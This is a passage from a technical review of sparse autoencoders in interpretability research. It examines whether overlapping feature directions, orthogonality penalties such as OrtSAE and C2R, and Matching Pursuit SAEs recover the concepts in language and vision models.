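| Siblings, or grandparent and grandchild | 2 | 0.08 |
| Aunt and niece | 3 | 0.02 |

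Random directions in Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions also typically overlap by 0.02, so only closely related concepts overlap more than chance would predict. The concept overlaps come from word counts, not Gemma's own vectors, but they conflict with the paraphrase by Costa and colleagues because parents and children overlap more than siblings do.

Nava and Wyart also repeated the test from Park and colleagues. In Gemma, and in vectors that they built from the fitted curve alone, the difference between child and parent was nearly orthogonal to the parent. When they shuffled the parents, it was far from orthogonal. They conclude that co-occurrence is enough to produce the pattern. But the shuffled comparison doesn't rule out the simpler explanation, since a randomly chosen parent usually doesn't contain the child's words. If the parent and child vectors are unrelated and equal in length, the cosine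 between the parent and the child minus the parent is −0.71, so any properly nested categories would be closer to orthogonal than the shuffled pairs.

Both of these studies of language models used unembeddings, but researchers usually train SAEs on activations from earlier layers. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) study hierarchies in those layers, including multi-token names such as "Babe Ruth", which belongs under "baseball player". According to Nava and Wyart, Sakata and colleagues show that a linear map can predict a general concept's representation from that of a more specific one. But a linear map can rotate and stretch vectors, so this result doesn't determine the angle between the parent and child concepts' vectors.

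### Weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used SAEs to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for concepts that need more than one dimension. They found the days of the week arranged in a circle, and the months of the year in another. They also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday.

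Since the search relied on SAEs, the SAEs might have created some of the structure. This is a real concern for the angles between SAE features, which absorption and hedging can change. It is less of a concern for the circles, because the researchers showed that they play a causal role in the models' calculations, which an artefact of the SAE would not. Prieto and colleagues also obtained circles of months and weekdays from text without any SAE.

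But a circle in a plot doesn't tell us the overlaps. Researchers usually draw these plots with principal components, which they compute after subtracting the average of the points. This removes anything that all seven days have in common, such as being a day of the week. The shared part can make a large difference to the overlaps, as we can see by adding one that is as long as the circular part:

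| Days apart | Overlap from an even circle alone | Overlap with a shared part of equal length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 2 | −0.22 | 0.39 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.05 |

The days of the week could form a perfect circle without any two of them having a negative overlap. An SAE's offset is the same for every token, so its weekday features would probably include most of the part that the days share.

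*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines the days of the week directly in a language model's activations. The researchers collected 49,678 web page excerpts ending in the name of a day and recorded that last token's activation in layer 28. Some activations appear to lie between two days. This could be because the model represents a continuous position in the week, or because the surrounding text shifts the activation for unrelated reasons. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the seven days in turn and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This removes any shift that the text causes equally for all seven days.

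As its title indicates, the paper disputes that the days form a continuous ring. The overlaps could be the same either way, since seven separate spokes can have the same angles between them as seven points on a ring. The number of features an SAE would need is more likely to differ, because seven features could represent seven spokes well but could only approximate a continuous position by mixing the features for neighbouring days.

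Circles can also arise when no concepts occur together more often than others. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, using each pair of numbers only once so that the numbers were uncorrelated. The network still arranged them in circles because it could add them using the sines and cosines of angles. Another network learned the compass directions between 1,000 American cities, and its vectors for the cities contained a map of the country. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the map coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those coordinates.

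Prieto and colleagues call these value-coding features because position along the direction represents a quantity, such as longitude, rather than whether a concept is present. The calendar circles in language models could have both origins. Training may produce them from the statistics of text, and the model may then use them for arithmetic.

### Incidental and structural interference

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons for concepts to share dimensions. The resulting interference is incidental if the network is merely saving space. For example, "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" hardly ever occur together, so a network can use the same dimensions for both, and an interpretability method should separate them. The interference is structural if the arrangement reflects a relationship between the concepts, such as the order of the weekdays,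 and separating them would lose information.

Ivanov and colleagues' main example has five concepts in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form an equilateral triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the third axis. An SAE would at best return five separate directions, without showing which belong together. Ivanov and colleagues recover the groups from the matrix F = WWᵀ, which doesn't depend on the order of the concepts. F stretches every vector in the triangle's plane by 1.5 and every vector along the coin's axis by 2. These factors are its eigenvalues, and each concept lies entirely within the eigenspace of one of them.

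The researchers prove that concepts fall into such spaces in toy networks that have filled all their dimensions. They haven't proved this for language models, although F can be computed for any weight matrix. Even in a toy network, the eigenvalues don't always separate the groups. Two triangles in separate planes would both have an eigenvalue of 1.5, so the method would put all six concepts in one space.

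The angles alone also cannot reveal whether an overlap is incidental or structural. Elhage and colleagues show that an equilateral triangle is the best arrangement in two dimensions for any three equally important and equally rare concepts. Three unrelated concepts could therefore have the same geometry as "rock", "paper" and "scissors".

We need other evidence to distinguish the two cases. We can compare the arrangement with how often the concepts occur together, as Prieto and colleagues do for the months. A match shows where the arrangement may have come from, but not whether the network uses it. To test that, we have to change the activations and see whether the network's answers change accordingly. Researchers have done this for only a few families, such as weekdays and months, so we don't know how much of the overlap in a language model is structural.

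## Does penalising overlap between features make them better?

Penalising overlap between features reduces absorption by more than half in most tests and makes reconstruction slightly worse, and a second group of researchers has reproduced this. It is less clear that the low overlap itself improves the features. Nobody has yet shown that a penalty leaves concepts intact when their directions really are close together in the network.

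### The argument from redundancy

Merged and absorbed features overlap the features they take from, as "red square" and "whole dog" did even though the underlying concepts were orthogonal. If a network's concepts are nearly orthogonal, a large overlap in the dictionary suggests that the SAE has stored something twice, and pushing the features apart should help separate the concepts. Till argued along these lines in 2024, and the concern about infinitely many decompositions in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* comes from that work.

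A penalty on overlap has to act on the decoder. An early objection was that features for combinations can already be nearly orthogonal, which would leave a penalty nothing to correct, but this is true of the encoder, not the decoder. The shallow encoder that told "red", "square" and "red square" apart had the vectors (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1.41, 1.41). The third is orthogonal to the other two, which point in opposite directions. The decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), so the redundancy appears as an overlap of 0.71 between "red square" and each of the other two features.

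The argument also assumes that the concepts are nearly orthogonal. Some methods make the same assumption without using a penalty. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* describes a sparsifier that chooses how many features to activate by matching the length of the code to the length of the activation. The two lengths agree if the active features are orthogonal. But if two features of strength 1 have an overlap of 0.6, the correct code has a squared length of 2, while the activation has a squared length of 3.2. The sparsifier would then tend to add features whose concepts are absent.

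### How OrtSAE penalises overlap

Korznikov and colleagues, who presented OrtSAE at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, start from a BatchTopK SAE and add one term to its loss. At each training step, they:

1. shuffle the 65,536 features and divide them into eight chunks of 8,192;
2. find, for each feature, the largest cosine between its decoder direction and any other in the same chunk;
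3. square these values and average them over all features;
4. multiply the average by 0.25 and add it to the loss.

Chunking cuts the number of comparisons to an eighth. Any two features land in the same chunk on about one step in eight, so with 500 million training tokens in batches of 2,048, each pair is compared about 30,000 times during training.

The cosine in step 2 is signed. Among 8,192 directions, a feature's largest cosine is practically always positive, so a neighbour with a cosine of −0.9 doesn't affect the penalty. The penalty therefore doesn't discourage opposed pairs, such as the two features an SAE may learn for a quantity that varies in both directions.

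*Superposition Without Interference?* instead sums the squares of all the overlaps, so an overlap of −0.9 is penalised as much as one of 0.9. To save time, it computes this sum on 1,024 randomly drawn features per step. Most of the sum is unavoidable. With 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, the Welch bound implies that a feature's squared overlaps with all the others add up to at least 27.4 on average, and for random directions the total is 28.4. One neighbour at 0.6 adds only 0.36. OrtSAE uses the maximum, which concentrates the penalty on the few large overlaps that training can reduce.

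### What changed in the features

Korznikov and colleagues trained OrtSAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, then repeated the comparison on layer 20 and on layer 20 of Llama 3 8B. These are the results for layer 20 of Gemma, with 70 features active per token:

| | BatchTopK | OrtSAE | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (higher is better) | 0.843 | 0.836 | 0.811 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.220 | 0.095 | 0.015 |
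| Composition (lower is better) | 0.490 | 0.340 | 0.349 |
| Spurious-correlation removal (higher is better) | 0.308 | 0.322 | 0.385 |

The strongest result is the fall in absorption, which is 57% here, 53% on Llama and 65% on layer 12 of Gemma. The penalty adds little to prediction loss. When the researchers replaced layer 12's activations with reconstructions, Gemma's loss rose from 2.4533 to 2.5312 with BatchTopK and to 2.5319 with OrtSAE.

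*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced the technique behind the composition score, which is to train a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. If the meta-SAE can rebuild those directions from a small set of shared parts, the original features were probably combinations of those parts. Korznikov and colleagues used a meta-SAE with 16,384 features, limited to an average of four per direction. Their composition score is the share of variance in the decoder directions that the meta-SAE explained.

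A penalty on overlap almost has to lower this score, because directions that are further apart share less structure for a meta-SAE to use. Even with random directions, a meta-SAE with a quarter as many features as the original could explain about 27% of the variance by memorising a quarter of the directions and fitting the rest as well as it can. OrtSAE's 0.340 is fairly close to that. The score also depends on more than overlap, since on Llama the ReLU SAE had closer neighbours than the BatchTopK SAE but a lower composition score.

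Some individual examples are more persuasive. One BatchTopK feature fires only on the word "Queen", and its direction is almost exactly the sum of two OrtSAE directions, one for "Queen" and one for titles and royalty in general. OrtSAE seems to have undone absorption here, since the general feature is no longer absorbed into the specific one. Another BatchTopK feature, for "jaw", splits into directions for the word itself, mouths, and the letters "aw". Korznikov and colleagues chose their examples from features that OrtSAE's directions could rebuild with a cosine above 0.95, so we can't infer from them how common such clean splits are.

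The claim that OrtSAE finds "9% more distinct features" means that 9% of its features have a cosine similarity below 0.2 with every feature in a BatchTopK SAE, compared with 1.5% for ordinary BatchTopK features. A feature can pass this test without representing anything. One pointing in a random direction would pass, because its cosine similarity with the nearest of 65,536 random directions is only about 0.09.

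The researchers tested whether the features had become easier to understand by having a language model describe 1,000 of them and then predict from each description which new texts would activate the feature. OrtSAE scored about the same as BatchTopK and Matryoshka. It also did no better at isolating concepts such as sentiment in a few features, or at changing one attribute of a city without disturbing others.

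It did somewhat better at removing spurious correlations, a task that involves deleting features so that, for example, a profession classifier stops relying on gender. The gain was small on Gemma's layer 20 and larger on Llama, where the score rose from 0.103 to 0.151. Matryoshka scored higher still on both, reaching 0.191 on Llama.

OrtSAE's advantage over Matryoshka is mainly in reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues also argue that it takes less computation to train, and put Matryoshka's training overhead at 50%. The overhead is smaller in their own timings: BatchTopK took 325 minutes, Matryoshka took 373, and an OrtSAE that computes the penalty only every fifth step took 361. Using 64 chunks instead of eight reduces OrtSAE's time to 340 minutes, but the penalty then misses more close pairs. Increasing the number of chunks from four to 64 raised the average nearest-neighbour cosine from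 0.10 to 0.20 and also increased absorption.

### Is low overlap what reduces absorption?

Matryoshka SAEs suggest that reducing overlap isn't the whole explanation for lower feature absorption. They have no overlap penalty, and their features have slightly closer neighbours than OrtSAE's, yet they show much less absorption.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, provide a useful check, because they trained OrtSAE again as a baseline for a penalty of their own, also called C2R. They used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 features and 100 active per token. The first two columns below are averages over five training runs:

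| | Nearest-neighbour overlap | Absorption | Spurious-correlation removal | Features that never fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 0.191 | 0.035 | 0.06% |
| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.086 | 4.61% |
| C2R | 0.099 | 0.066 | 0.105 | 0.90% |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 | 0.117 | 0.10% |

OrtSAE's main result holds up. Its 95% confidence interval for absorption is 0.082 ± 0.020, well clear of BatchTopK's 0.191 ± 0.024, and the researchers who found this had a rival method to promote. C2R's lead over OrtSAE is within the noise, at 0.066 ± 0.019. (Jin and colleagues also claim the best score for "composition", but they measure it by the nearest-neighbour overlap, which is what their penalty reduces. It isn't the meta-SAE score.)

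In the same experiments, overlap and absorption did not always rise and fall together. With a weaker C2R penalty, the nearest-neighbour overlap was 0.168, a little below Matryoshka's, but absorption was 0.135, almost four times Matryoshka's. On Qwen3-8B, a newer language model, the ordinary BatchTopK SAE had a high overlap of 0.268 but an absorption score of only 0.007, so there was hardly any absorption for a penalty to remove, at least on the first-letter test that produces this score.

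One reason may be that some absorption produces very little overlap, such as the 0.12 between the "short" feature and "starts with S". OrtSAE's penalty squares the overlap, so 0.12 adds about a thirty-fifth as much to the penalty as the 0.71 between "animal" and "whole dog". An overlap of 0.12 is also barely above the 0.08 that a feature would have with its nearest neighbour in a chunk of random directions. A penalty strong enough to remove such cases would have to push overlap across the whole dictionary well below chance.

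The last column shows that almost 5% of OrtSAE's features never fired in this run, roughly 75 times the share for BatchTopK. If the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained had a similar share, and if their count of distinct features included them, features that never fire could make up as much as half of the 9%.

### Weighting the penalty by activation

Jin and colleagues suggest why a penalty like OrtSAE's might do this damage. The penalty on two overlapping features is the same however rarely they fire, but a feature's benefit to reconstruction grows with how often it fires. For a feature that is rare or has only just begun to form, the penalty can therefore outweigh the benefit of keeping its current direction. They also object that OrtSAE addresses absorption only indirectly, through the decoder, although absorption is defined by when features fire.

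C2R therefore multiplies overlap by activation. For each feature i with nearest neighbour j, again within a chunk, the penalty is

ρᵢⱼ² (‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

where ‖zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of feature i's squared activations over a batch of inputs, and negative overlaps count as zero. The loss includes the average of this over all features, with a weight of 5.

Taking the norm over a batch, not over a single input, penalises splitting one concept between two features. Suppose a concept occurs at strength 1 on 100 inputs. If one feature is active on all of them, its norm is 10. If two features are active on 50 inputs each, each has a norm of 7.07, and the total is 14.1. An L1 penalty would be 100 in both cases.

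The effect on absorption is less clear-cut. Take a batch with 25 dogs and 75 other animals, where "animal" and what a dog adds both have strength 1. The L1 total is 125 for the orthogonal dictionary and 110 for the fully absorbed one, so L1 favours absorption. The sums of norms are 15.0 and 15.7, which favours the orthogonal dictionary. But a dictionary in between, where the child feature's direction is (0.37, 1) scaled to length one, has the lowest sum, 14.5. Jin and colleagues' guarantee against absorption covers only the range above this turning point, which included 88.1% of the 4,555 absorbed pairs they examined. Below it, preventing absorption depends on the factor ρ², which makes the penalty zero when the features are orthogonal.

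Neither factor in the C2R penalty depends on whether the two features fire together, although Jin and colleagues describe it as a penalty on the co-activation of similar features. Features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" would incur the full penalty if both fired somewhere in the batch, even if they never fired together. Costa and Tolooshams criticise OrtSAE for ignoring whether overlapping features fire together, and this part of their criticism also applies to C2R.

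Adding co-activation to the penalty wouldn't solve the problem, because "animal" and "whole dog" never fire together, and neither do "Monday" and "Tuesday". We want to separate the first pair and keep the second close, but a penalty based only on overlap and co-activation has to treat them almost alike. The pairs differ because the network represents "animal" on dogs but doesn't represent "Monday" on Tuesdays, which we can learn only by examining the network's activations.

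A penalty on activations alone would have the same limitation. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) removes the decoder and relies on a decorrelation penalty to prevent redundant features. This should work on near-copies, because they fire together. But two rare features that never fire together have only a slight negative correlation, whether or not one has absorbed the other.

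### Do concepts that really overlap survive?

One test of whether concepts are orthogonal is how much the penalty harms reconstruction. If many concepts had close directions, forcing the features apart should do noticeable harm. On layer 20 of Gemma, explained variance was only 0.007 lower with OrtSAE, which is encouraging, but an average over all tokens can miss severe damage to a few concepts. Suppose the names of weekdays made up one token in a thousand and the SAE failed on them completely. If those tokens varied as much as any others, explained variance would fall by only 0.001. A loss of 0.007 could therefore include complete failure on several such groups of tokens.

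The same SAE's average nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.112 doesn't settle the question either. Jin and colleagues' lowest reported average for Gemma was 0.066, with both penalties applied. If most of OrtSAE's features were at that level, an average of 0.112 would still allow about one in six to have a neighbour at 0.35. The weekdays might be among them, but neither group reports checking.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C2R could suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately aligned. They point out that over 99% of C2R's features remain in use, but a feature can stay in use after the penalty has moved it away from its concept. A toy model with concepts at known, non-zero overlaps would test this more directly. The toy models that demonstrated absorption and hedging used orthogonal concepts, so a penalty on overlap is bound to look good in them.

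*Superposition Without Interference?* instead avoids the question by changing the network. The researchers fine-tuned an existing SAE with their penalty and inserted it after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, so that all information had to pass through it. They then trained the language model on mathematical problems to work with the SAE. Accuracy on a standard set of school-level problems didn't differ significantly between penalty strengths.

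They then swapped features that represent first names while the model was generating text. In one case, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", and the model solved the same problem about "Aquaman", still arriving at 624 pages. They report that stronger penalties allowed more isolated changes over 3,960 such examples. This is good evidence that a language model can learn to work with more orthogonal features, and that such features are convenient to edit. We can't tell from it whether the original model's concepts were orthogonal, because the model adapted to the dictionary.

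### Penalising cross-talk instead

It is also possible to penalise the interference that overlap causes and leave the overlap alone. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, do this with the general features of a two-level SAE. Their penalty is

‖WᵀD − diag(WᵀD)‖ / (p² − p)

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The entries that remain after removing the diagonal are the dot products wᵢᵀdⱼ between one feature's encoder vector and another's decoder direction. If they were all zero, then running the encoder again on the SAE's own output would give each feature a score that didn't depend on which others had been active.

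Decoder directions can overlap even when both cross terms are zero, as in the two-feature example, where the decoder directions overlap by 0.6 and the separate encoder vectors are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). To respond fully to its own direction and not at all to one that overlaps it by ρ, an encoder vector needs a length of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.25 at an overlap of 0.6 and about 7 for near-copies with an overlap of 0.99. A vector that long would also amplify noise and other concepts. In principle, then, the penalty discourages duplicates far more than it discourages moderately related features, although the cross terms can't all be zero when there are more features than dimensions.

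Muchane and colleagues hoped that penalising overlap would make features easier to combine, but they say they are unsure whether it does because they know of no good way to measure this. They did observe that the penalty kept the share of unused features well under 1%, the opposite of what Jin and colleagues found for OrtSAE. Its effect on the geometry may be slight. For 16,384 features with typical cross terms of 0.02, the formula gives about one millionth, which the training loss multiplies by 0.1. Unless the training code scales the term differently, it would have very little influence compared with the reconstruction error on any feature in regular use.

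## Can an encoder that selects features one at a time learn overlapping ones?

An encoder that selects features one at a time can learn overlapping features if they rarely fire together. It handles overlap less well when both are active on the same input. MP-SAE, the main design of this kind, reconstructs activations better than shallow SAEs at the same sparsity, but in later tests its features matched known concepts less well.

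### Matching Pursuit step by step

Matching Pursuit is a signal-processing algorithm that Mallat and Zhang published in 1993. It keeps a residual, the part of the input that it hasn't explained yet, which at first is the whole input. Each step has three parts:

1. Take the dot product of the residual with every direction in the dictionary.
2. Choose the feature with the highest score, and add that score to its activation.
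3. Subtract the score times the feature's direction from the residual.

MP-SAE uses this procedure as its encoder. It computes the scores from the decoder's directions, so it needs no separate encoder matrix and has about half the usual number of parameters. The encoder runs either for a fixed number of steps k or until the residual is small enough.

Take the directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) again, with the first concept at strength 1 and the second at 0.5. The activation is x = d₁ + 0.5 d₂ = (1.3, 0.4), which has a length of 1.36. Two steps of Matching Pursuit go as follows:

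| Step | Score of d₁ | Score of d₂ | Choice | New residual | Its length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | d₁ at 1.3 | (0, 0.4) | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.32 | d₂ at 0.32 | (−0.19, 0.14) | 0.24 |

A tied one-pass encoder without a bias would use both of the first scores, 1.3 and 1.1, as activations, and its error would be 0.82. Matching Pursuit does much better because it removes the first feature's contribution before it scores the second. But its code is (1.3, 0.32) instead of the correct (1, 0.5), because the first activation includes the part of d₂'s contribution that lies along d₁. In general, if the stronger concept has strength z₁, the weaker has strength z₂, and their overlap is a positive ρ, Matching Pursuit's activations are z₁ + ρz₂ and (1 − ρ²)z₂.

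Orthogonal Matching Pursuit, also from 1993, fixes this. It chooses features in the same way, but after each choice it uses least squares to refit the activations of all the features chosen so far. Here the refit after the second step gives exactly (1, 0.5). MP-SAE doesn't include the refit.

### Three properties and their limits

Costa and colleagues restate three properties of Matching Pursuit. The first is that the residual after each step is orthogonal to the feature just chosen, as (0, 0.4) is to d₁. The next feature can still overlap the last one, as d₂ overlaps d₁ by 0.6. A feature that overlaps the last choice by ρ can score at most √(1 − ρ²) times the length of the residual. This limit is 14% of the length for a near-copy with an overlap of 0.99, 80% at 0.6, and 94% at 0.35. Subtracting the chosen feature therefore almost rules out choosing a near-duplicate next, but puts a moderately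 overlapping feature at only a slight disadvantage.

The residual also doesn't have to stay orthogonal to features chosen earlier. After the second step, its dot product with d₁ is −0.19. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that the residual in trained MP-SAEs is often nearly orthogonal to all the features chosen so far, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee this.

The second property is that the error never rises. If the directions have length one, each step lowers the squared length of the residual by the square of the score. In this example, the squared length falls from 1.85 to 0.16 and then to 0.06.

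With unlimited steps, the reconstruction converges to the dictionary's closest approximation of the activation. A dictionary with more features than dimensions can normally produce any point, so the reconstruction converges to the activation itself. The same is true of a dictionary of random directions, so convergence is not evidence that the features match concepts.

The convergence result doesn't carry over directly to MP-SAE, because Mallat and Zhang's algorithm chooses the score with the largest absolute value, while the algorithm that Costa and colleagues print chooses the largest signed score. After the second step in the example, the scores are −0.19 and 0. The original algorithm would choose d₁ again, at −0.19, then d₂, and keep alternating. Every two steps would cut the error by 64%, and the code would approach (1, 0.5). The signed version has no positive score left to choose, so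 its error stays at 0.24. In a dictionary of thousands of features, some other feature will nearly always have a positive score, so MP-SAE would continue by activating a third feature whose concept is absent.

Another guarantee does concern whether the algorithm finds the right features. Costa and colleagues cite earlier work by Peotta and Vandergheynst showing that Matching Pursuit can recover the active features of a highly coherent dictionary if the large overlaps are confined to small groups. For concepts such as weekdays, this condition is more realistic than the one-pass guarantee's, which requires low coherence across the entire dictionary.

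### Which overlaps survive training?

When only the second concept is present, a tied one-pass encoder may activate both features, but Matching Pursuit selects d₂ and subtracts its contribution, leaving no residual. The true directions reconstruct the input perfectly, so training should leave them unchanged. An MP-SAE should therefore be able to learn "Monday" and "Tuesday" however much their directions overlap in the network, as long as no token activates both.

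When both concepts are present, two steps with the true directions leave an error of

z₂ρ√(1 − ρ²)

which is zero if the directions are orthogonal. The orthogonal pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs every mixture of the two concepts exactly in two steps, so training can still lower the error by separating features that fire together. The incentive is much weaker than in a tied one-pass SAE. In the example, the squared error is 0.058 instead of 0.67. Orthogonal Matching Pursuit would remove it altogether, because refitting reconstructs any mixture of the chosen features exactly, whatever the angle between them.

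This fits the Babel scores, which were high for MP-SAE's whole dictionary and low for the features it selected together. It also means that MP-SAE still favors orthogonality among co-active features, and that the method will perform best in experiments where overlapping features never fire together.

### A tree of 20 concepts

*From Flat to Hierarchical* proposes MP-SAE for hierarchies, on the assumption that networks arrange them with what it calls conditional orthogonality. Give every concept i a level ℓ(i) in the hierarchy. A dictionary is conditionally orthogonal if

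DᵢᵀDⱼ = 0 whenever ℓ(i) ≠ ℓ(j)

Concepts at the same level may overlap by any amount. This reasonably describes real networks only if each child direction represents just what the child adds to its parent.

The paper tests the idea on data with known concepts. There are 20 concepts in 20 dimensions, 11 of them parents, and three of the parents have three children each. Exactly one parent is active on each input. If it has children, one of them is active as well 60% of the time, so an input has 1.36 active concepts on average. Active concepts have strengths of about 1.5. The researchers started from orthogonal directions, then mixed the directions of siblings to give them a chosen overlap, and trained four kinds of SAE at each setting:

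| Overlap between siblings | ReLU and BatchTopK | Matryoshka | MP-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Children absorb their parents | Some runs avoid absorption, but siblings get negative overlaps | Recovers all directions and codes |
| 0.3 | Absorption, with some sibling overlap | Inconsistent, and misses the sibling overlap | Recovers all directions and codes |
| 0.6 | Partly capture the sibling overlap | Misses the sibling overlap | Partly recovers the sibling overlap and keeps the levels apart |
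| 0.9 | Capture some overlap among children | Poor | Uses one child feature per parent |

The failure at 0.9 is understandable. If three children overlap one another by 0.9, a single direction midway between them accounts for 93% of the squared length of each, so an encoder loses little by using one feature for all three.

The result at low overlap is impressive, but the test suits MP-SAE in several ways. The overlapping concepts are siblings, which never occur together. A parent and child do occur together, but their directions are exactly orthogonal, so Matching Pursuit gives the correct code without refitting. There is also no superposition, since the test has 20 concepts in 20 dimensions, and each SAE could have a feature for every concept.

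The training conditions differed too. The other SAEs had a sparsity target of 1.36 active features on average, while MP-SAE had none. It ran until the length of the residual fell below 0.05 or it stopped adding new features. Absorption reduces the number of active features, which helps an SAE meet a sparsity target but matters less when the SAE can use as many steps as it needs. The experiment can't separate the advantage of having no target from the effect of selecting features one at a time.

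### Images, captions and a variable k

The clearest result on real activations is that MP-SAE reconstructs them better than shallow SAEs do. *From Flat to Hierarchical* compared them on SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT, training on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. MP-SAE explained more of the variance on all four at similar sparsity. Costa and colleagues found the same on handwritten digits, where, with ten active features per image, MP-SAE kept improving as they enlarged the dictionary while the shallow SAEs levelled off.

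The user of an MP-SAE can also change k after training. Each step only adds to the reconstruction, so the user can stop early for a rough description or continue until the error is acceptable. On DINOv2, the MP-SAE's error fell steadily as k grew. TopK SAEs often got worse when k differed from its training value, because their decoders had adapted to sums of exactly k features. ReLU SAEs levelled off because they had no more positive scores to add. The same contrast appeared in a four-layer language model trained on simple stories. Beyond the 100 features used in training, the TopK SAE's error rose sharply, while the MP-SAE's continued to fall. Being able to change k is useful when the right L0 is unknown, but the user can't tell from a falling error at which step the features stop representing concepts.

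Another result concerns models that represent images and text in one space. CLIP places a picture of a zebra and the caption "a zebra in the savannah" near each other, so one might expect an SAE to learn a single "zebra" feature for both. Shallow SAEs tend to learn separate features for images and for captions instead. To measure this, the researchers trained SAEs with five active features on about 100,000 images and 500,000 captions, and gave each feature i a modality score:

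E_image[zᵢ] / (E_image[zᵢ] + E_text[zᵢ])

The numerator is the feature's average activation on images, and the denominator is that average plus its average activation on captions. A score of 1 means the feature fires only on images, and a score of 0 means it fires only on captions. Scores for shallow SAEs clustered near 0 and 1, while those for MP-SAE were spread much more evenly, with many in the middle. The pattern was the same on SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2.

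The suggested explanation is that the first steps remove the general differences between images and captions, so what remains of a picture and its caption can be similar enough to activate the same feature. This is plausible, but a score near 0.5 only requires a feature to be about equally active on images and captions. A feature that fired on pictures of zebras and captions about trains would also score 0.5, as would one that fitted meaningless leftovers in both. A more convincing test would be whether these features fire more often on a picture and its own caption than on mismatched pairs.

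A similar ambiguity affects how the paper measures the variety of active feature combinations. It uses the effective rank of the co-activation matrix ZᵀZ, calculated by scaling the eigenvalues to sum to one and taking the exponential of their entropy. On the vision model, the effective rank grew steadily with k for MP-SAE and saturated for the others. On the small language model, it rose and then fell. The researchers interpret the steady growth as MP-SAE discovering modular structure, but varied combinations could equally come from late steps that pick whichever feature happens to match a small, irregular residual.

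### When the best next step is the wrong feature

A greedy algorithm takes the largest improvement available now, even if another choice would lead to a better result later. The earlier dictionary has "red" at (1, 0), "square" at (0, 1) and "red square" at (0.71, 0.71). If an input contains red at strength 1 and square at 0.5, the features score 1, 0.5 and 1.06, so Matching Pursuit chooses "red square" first. It then adds "red" at 0.25, leaving an error of 0.25. Choosing "red" and "square" would have reconstructed the input perfectly in the same number of steps. With these three features, Matching Pursuit chooses "red square" first whenever the weaker concept is more than 41% as strong as the stronger one. Orthogonal Matching Pursuit would make the same first choice.

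Sequential selection also makes absorption easier. In the dictionary with "animal" at (1, 0) and "whole dog" at (0.71, 0.71), a shallow SAE needs a special encoder vector, (1, −1), to keep "animal" off when there is a dog. An MP-SAE doesn't need one because it selects "whole dog" first, and subtracting that feature leaves no "animal" to find. When the number of steps is limited, the MP-SAE can use the saved step to reconstruct something else.

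The digits that Costa and colleagues studied may be an example of the preference for combinations. Their MP-SAE usually started with a feature that looks like a whole digit and then corrected the outline with pen strokes. They see this as a coarse-to-fine hierarchy. But a whole digit is also a combination of strokes, and an algorithm that takes the largest improvement first would select such combinations whether or not they are the concepts we are looking for. Nobody knows whether the true decomposition of MNIST digits is into whole digits with corrections or into strokes alone.

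*From Flat to Hierarchical* presents MP-SAE as a tool for studying a particular kind of concept structure, not as a "superior" SAE. It warns that greedy selection can be far from the best overall choice, may be fragile under heavy noise, and may work poorly for concepts without a hierarchy. Still, it takes better reconstruction as indirect evidence that MP-SAE finds features that shallow SAEs miss. That inference is weak because, as *Sparse but Wrong* showed, a wrong dictionary can have lower reconstruction error than the correct one at a low L0.

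### A larger test with known concepts

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested the inference on synthetic activations much closer in scale to a language model's. Their benchmark has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Two-thirds of the concepts belong to 128 trees. A child can be active only when its parent is, and siblings can't be active together. Some concepts are far more common than others, and concepts are weakly correlated. They trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 features each, at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five runs per setting.

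They scored the SAEs in three ways. The first was the share of variance explained. The second was the average cosine between the directions of each feature and its paired concept, with each feature paired with a different concept. The third was an F1 score, which combines how often a feature's best-matching concept is present when the feature fires with how often the feature fires when that concept is present.

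MP-SAE explained the most variance, but its features matched the concepts poorly on both measures. Matryoshka SAEs had the best match, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, despite reconstructing poorly. Supervised classifiers trained directly on the activations reached 0.97, so the activations contained enough information for a better match. The contrast between MP-SAE and Matryoshka SAEs persisted when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, the frequency of the concepts and the depth of the trees.

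Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the number of concepts fixed, which increases the chance overlap between concepts. As the dimensions decreased, the shallow SAEs explained less variance and MP-SAE explained more, but MP-SAE's features matched the concepts less well. They conclude that MP-SAE uses the accidental overlaps to reduce its error.

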